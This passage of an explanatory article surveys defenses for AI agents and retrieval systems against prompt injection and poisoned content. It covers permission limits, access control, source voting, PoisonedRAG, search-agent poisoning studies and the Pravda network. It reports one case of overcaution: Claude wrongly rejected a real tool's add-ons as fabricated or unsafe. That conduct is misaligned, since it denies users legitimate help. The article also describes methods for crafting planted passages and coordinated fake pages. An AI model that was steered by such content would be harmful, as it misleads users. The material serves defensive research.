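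CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents, while enforcing its rules, compared with 84% for the same agent without protection. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, and it requires someone to write the rules. It works poorly when the plan depends on what the agent reads, as when a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks". The reader can still return a false summary, because the rules control where information goes but don't check whether it is true.

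Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it is meant to prevent indirect injection through fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. Dziemian and colleagues want more developers to use designs of this kind, because their competition found weaknesses that many models share. Such designs protect users only if the rules cover the harmful action. Most people would let an email assistant mark an email as read, so there is unlikely to be a rule against it.

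### Limited permissions and human approval

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. If the hotel agent could read web pages but not the mailbox, it couldn't reach any private messages, even if it followed the instructions on the review page. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the tools and access that each task requires, and having ordinary software check every tool call against what the user is allowed to do. That check has to be outside the model, since an attack that fools the model could also make it skip the check.

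Limiting permissions makes an agent less useful. People want a single assistant that can read their mail, search the web and send replies, which are the three abilities an attacker needs it to have. A developer can ease this tradeoff between safety and usefulness by changing permissions during a task. For example, the agent might lose the ability to contact new addresses as soon as it has read an untrusted page, but it could still send a hotel comparison to a colleague the user had named.

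Some actions are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to ban. TechRepublic says a person should approve payments, data exports, changes to access rights and anything destructive. This works best if the software shows that person the action itself, such as an email's actual recipient and full text, because an attacker who has taken control of the model can also control how the model describes the action.

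Every request for approval interrupts the user, and people who see dozens a day tend to click through them. Users can't easily check an agent's actions afterward either. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agents record their tool calls, but the records are often too long and complicated for people to inspect. Developers therefore have to limit approval requests to a small number of serious actions.

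### Leaks from document databases

A document database can leak information even if nobody plants instructions in it. Suppose a company puts all its files in one index, including a salary spreadsheet that only the personnel department may open, and the retrieval software can read all of them. When an employee in another department asks what their manager earns, the software finds the spreadsheet and puts the relevant rows in the model's input.

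Telling the model not to reveal salaries is weak protection, because an employee can rephrase the question or ask for the data in another form. In *The Good and the Bad*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed that carefully written questions could make RAG systems repeat passages from their private databases. It is safer for the search software to check the employee's access rights and keep forbidden passages from reaching the model.

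This check works better before the search than after it. If the software picks the five best passages first and then removes the forbidden ones, it may remove four of the five and leave the model with too little to answer from. If it searches only the passages the employee is allowed to read, it returns the best five of those. To do this, the index has to store the access rights for every passage and update them when they change. Otherwise someone who has lost access to a file could still get its contents from the assistant.

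The index also needs protection, because the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent passages can reveal their text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their vectors. Their attack requires access to the model that made the vectors, which is often publicly available. A company that gives an outside firm its vectors but not its documents may therefore still be sharing much of the text.

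Access control doesn't stop prompt injection, because an agent normally acts with its user's rights. In EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved only documents the employee was allowed to see, and the attack exploited that access. Access control does limit the damage, because an attack can reach only what the targeted user can open. For example, an attack on the head of personnel's assistant can reach the salary spreadsheet, but the same attack on a junior employee's assistant can't.

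### Much harder to attack, but not guaranteed

Observers disagree about how close prompt injection is to being solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's test of 129 browser scenarios, in which no attack succeeded. It also reports OpenAI's statement from the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic still treats prevention as one of its highest priorities. PYMNTS describes even a 1% attack success rate in one of Anthropic's earlier tests as a meaningful risk.

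The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter on the post disputes that general prevention is impossible, arguing that the paper Schneier relies on concerns users who deliberately get around a model's rules. The commenter thinks models that read one undivided stream of text may always be somewhat open to confusion, but that models with a different design might not be. CaMeL supports part of this objection because it can guarantee that certain actions won't happen, though it does so with software around the models and only for actions its rules cover.

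Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that even a 0.5% attack success rate is serious because agents may read thousands of outside texts a day. Most of those texts are harmless, though. If an agent reads 2,000 a day and one in a thousand contains an attack, a 0.5% success rate means about one successful attack every 100 days. A company with 10,000 such agents would have about 100 a day.

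This calculation assumes that attackers send untested attacks. Many of the same models are publicly available, so an attacker can practice in private and send only an attack that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker can use the low average success rate to estimate how long finding a working attack is likely to take, but the rate is a poor guide to how often that attack will work afterward. A more resistant model makes the search longer and more expensive, which will deter many attackers. An agent that could empty a bank account still needs limits on its permissions that hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

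## Protecting the model from false content planted for it to find

A poisoned document contains a false claim or a disguised advertisement that someone wrote so that a system would retrieve and repeat it. Unlike indirect prompt injection, it includes no hidden instructions, so a detector that looks for them will miss it. If someone plants a page that gives Thierry Henry's year of birth as 1967, a model that reports its sources faithfully will give the wrong year and cite the page, and the citation will pass a support check.

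### Being retrieved and being believed

A poisoned document succeeds only if it appears in the search results and the model relies on it over the other text it has been given and what it learned in training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to meet both requirements. One part of each planted passage resembled the question, so that the retriever would rank the passage highly, and the other part stated the false answer as fact. The attacker could add text to the collection but could not read the collection or use the model.

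The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, and seven other models gave it 88% to 97% of the time. Each planted passage combined a question-like part with a false statement, and the attack worked best with both. Passages with only the question-like part always reached the model but succeeded 3% of the time. Passages with only the false statement made up about half of the search results and succeeded 69% of the time.

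The system retrieved five passages per question, so the attacker's five usually filled the whole prompt. When the researchers controlled the mixture themselves, the attack success rate depended on how many of the five passages were planted:

| Planted passages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that such attacks work only when planted passages outnumber passages with the correct answer. The 48% for a single planted passage seems to contradict this, but the other four passages may not have contained the correct answer, since the system answered only 70% of the questions correctly even without an attack.

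### Tests on models that search the web

Newer models vary widely in how easily planted pages mislead them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The test replaced one or three of the ten Google results with planted pages, and an attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's product or service. The success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The first search always returned a planted page, so these figures measure only how often such pages misled the models once retrieved.

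| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text written as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search extract for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different kinds of page that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

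Hidden instructions almost never worked, probably because developers now train models to resist them. False evidence worked much better, even on Gemini 3 Flash when the evidence was hidden in the same parts of the page as the instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted results might be coordinated and used the other results to answer. But it was also suspicious of real products. In a separate test, the researchers asked for add-ons for the agent OpenClaw without planting any pages. Claude gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When the researchers planted pages about a fictitious add-on, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and gave the command to install it.

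An attacker can avoid the work of getting a new page into the search results by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents often retrieve the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to, however a user words the question. They simulated adding about 13 words to the search extract of one such page per topic, and measured how often the finished report mentioned a fictitious product or business:

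P(mention) = P(page retrieved) · P(mention | page retrieved)

The rate was about 31% (0.606 × 0.506) for Co-STORM, an open research agent, and 37% and 22% for two other open agents. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, since that would have meant publishing false content on the real web. They did find that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to sites with user-written content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent.

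Repeated searching gives an agent more chances to find both contrary evidence and planted pages. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that other pages often dilute the effect of a single planted one, but that attacks work much better if the attacker can add a result to every search. *FORGE* (2026) argues that even one planted page can be enough if the agent finds it early, because that page can steer later searches toward others.

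Being able to recognize misleading text doesn't fully protect an agent. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes 5,933 passages that several models had consistently classified as misleading when asked to check them. Research agents could still adopt the passages' false conclusions in their own reports.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant content for chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites launched in 2022. It republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time in its tests. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots, and DFRLab also considers this almost certain in *Pravda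 in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, so the claims may reach models through training as well as search.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer data voids as another explanation. A data void is a topic that few reliable pages cover, so a search returns whatever exists. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from narrow prompts about details that only Pravda sites covered. If the network had influenced the chatbots more broadly, they should also have cited its sites in answers about well-known false claims. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of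 them, and counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

Ridl, an online journal about Russia, points out that the two explanations are compatible. NewsGuard's explains why the pages exist, and the data void explains why a search returns them. Someone who publishes millions of articles will inevitably cover subjects that nobody else does. An invented event is also a data void at first, because reliable outlets have no reason to report on something that didn't happen.

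Separate evidence suggests that other Russian groups want to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents include plans to influence search engines and chatbots with websites resembling Wikipedia. The company had at least three of these sites built, but their hosting provider blocked them. The leak doesn't show that the sites influenced any chatbot, and it doesn't concern the Pravda network.

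How often chatbots repeat propaganda depends heavily on the questions they are asked. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the disinformation-tracking group GDI, covers topics selected for having little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but these figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

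Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used a much larger and broader set of 6,000 questions, based on both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. Most people asking about the war are therefore unlikely to get propaganda, but someone who asks about an obscure village may well get it.

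### Generative engine optimization

Companies also try to influence AI answers through generative engine optimization, which means writing pages so that AI answers feature them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as putting prices where software can read them, but a company can also use it to plant fake recommendations.

*AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on rewriting pages to make them more prominent in a system's answers, and the results are mixed. One paper found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could increase its share of an answer, provided the system had already retrieved the page. A later benchmark found that most such rewriting had no effect or lowered a page's ranking, and that traditional search optimization worked better. A review of 45 studies found no technique with a stable effect across platforms.

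Finder and colleagues work for ora, a company that scores how easily AI agents can read websites. They compared agents' answers about 1,056 businesses, half with sites that agents could easily read and half without. Agents clearly recommended the businesses with readable sites 1.9 times as often as the others. The researchers matched the two groups on fame and how widely other sites mentioned them, but the groups may still have differed in other ways. Agents' answers were also 41% more accurate when they came from a business's own site than when they relied on other pages, so some optimization of sites for agents helps users too.

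An attack that works today may stop working after a software update. Finder and colleagues cite measurements showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by between 86% and 95% within a week in August 2026. This drop would have made comments planted on Reddit much less useful to an attacker.

People already plant such comments. After a draft of Zhang and colleagues' study became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that advertisers or other bad actors were targeting the forums. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of Co-STORM's reports recommended a nonexistent compound.

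### Choosing which sites to trust

The simplest defense is an allowlist, which limits retrieval to approved sites. It works well only if those sites cover the question and attackers can't write on them. A hospital can meet both conditions for its own treatment guidelines. A restaurant guide would struggle to, because much of the useful information comes from the public. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, so it is a less safe choice than it might seem.

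A blocklist, which excludes known bad sites, keeps more of the web available. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms with user-written content, Co-STORM retrieved an average of 10.2 pages instead of 12.5, and the quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider the loss important, because the score may not reflect the value of firsthand experience.

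Blocking a site doesn't necessarily keep its claims out of a model's answers. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers for which Claude retrieved one of them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Other sites may have carried the same stories, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

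### Comparing what the sources say

Software can limit the influence of any one page by having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking the most common answer. When a model reads all the passages together, a single persuasive one can affect how it interprets the others. Suppose the system retrieves five passages about Henry, and the genuine ones give 1977 while the planted ones give 1967. With separate answers, the final answer is 1977 if two passages are planted, but 1967 if three are.

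The vote is less secure if some genuine passages don't contain the answer. With two planted passages, 1977 wins outright only if all three genuine ones produce it. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, and otherwise produces no answer, the chance of winning is

0.8³ ≈ 51%

There is also a 38% chance of a tie, in which case the system could abstain. Retrieving more passages means the attacker has to plant more false ones, but it also takes more calls to the model. Voting also fails when no single passage contains all the facts needed to answer the question.

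Reliability ratings can help by giving better sources more weight. If there are two possible answers, sources make mistakes independently, and a source is right with probability *r*, the best weight for its vote is

weight = log[r / (1 − r)]

A source that is right half the time gets no weight. Suppose the three planted pages are on little-known sites rated 0.6, and the two genuine ones are on sites rated 0.9. The votes for 1967 then weigh about 1.2 in total and those for 1977 about 4.4, so the correct answer wins despite having fewer votes. But if the attacker gets the false year onto three sites rated 0.9, the false year wins by 6.6 to 4.4. Ratings therefore need to distinguish a site's own articles from comments that anyone can post there. New sites are hard to rate because they have no record.

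Both methods overcount pages that share an author or source. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with planted pages that seemed to come from different sources. One page succeeded 39% of the time, two pages 55% and three pages 77%. Repeating the same page made little difference, so the model seems to have discounted obvious copies but not coordinated pages. A better system would require agreement between independent sources, and would test independence by checking who owns the sites and whether the pages cite one another. This works poorly for claims that have only one original source, such as a company's announcement of its new chief executive.

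Telling a model to scrutinize and compare its sources helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that such instructions reduced the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

When sources disagree, the system can show the user the competing answers and who published each one. This only helps if the user reads them and can judge the publishers. It can also make a false claim look like one side of a real dispute. Alyukov and colleagues looked at answers that cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, and found that about a third treated the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

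In a data void, a model may find no conflicting sources to show the user. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. In one answer, Mistral said yes and cited the Russian defense ministry without any warning. Claude also reported the ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. That gives the user a reason to doubt the claim even though no page contradicts it.
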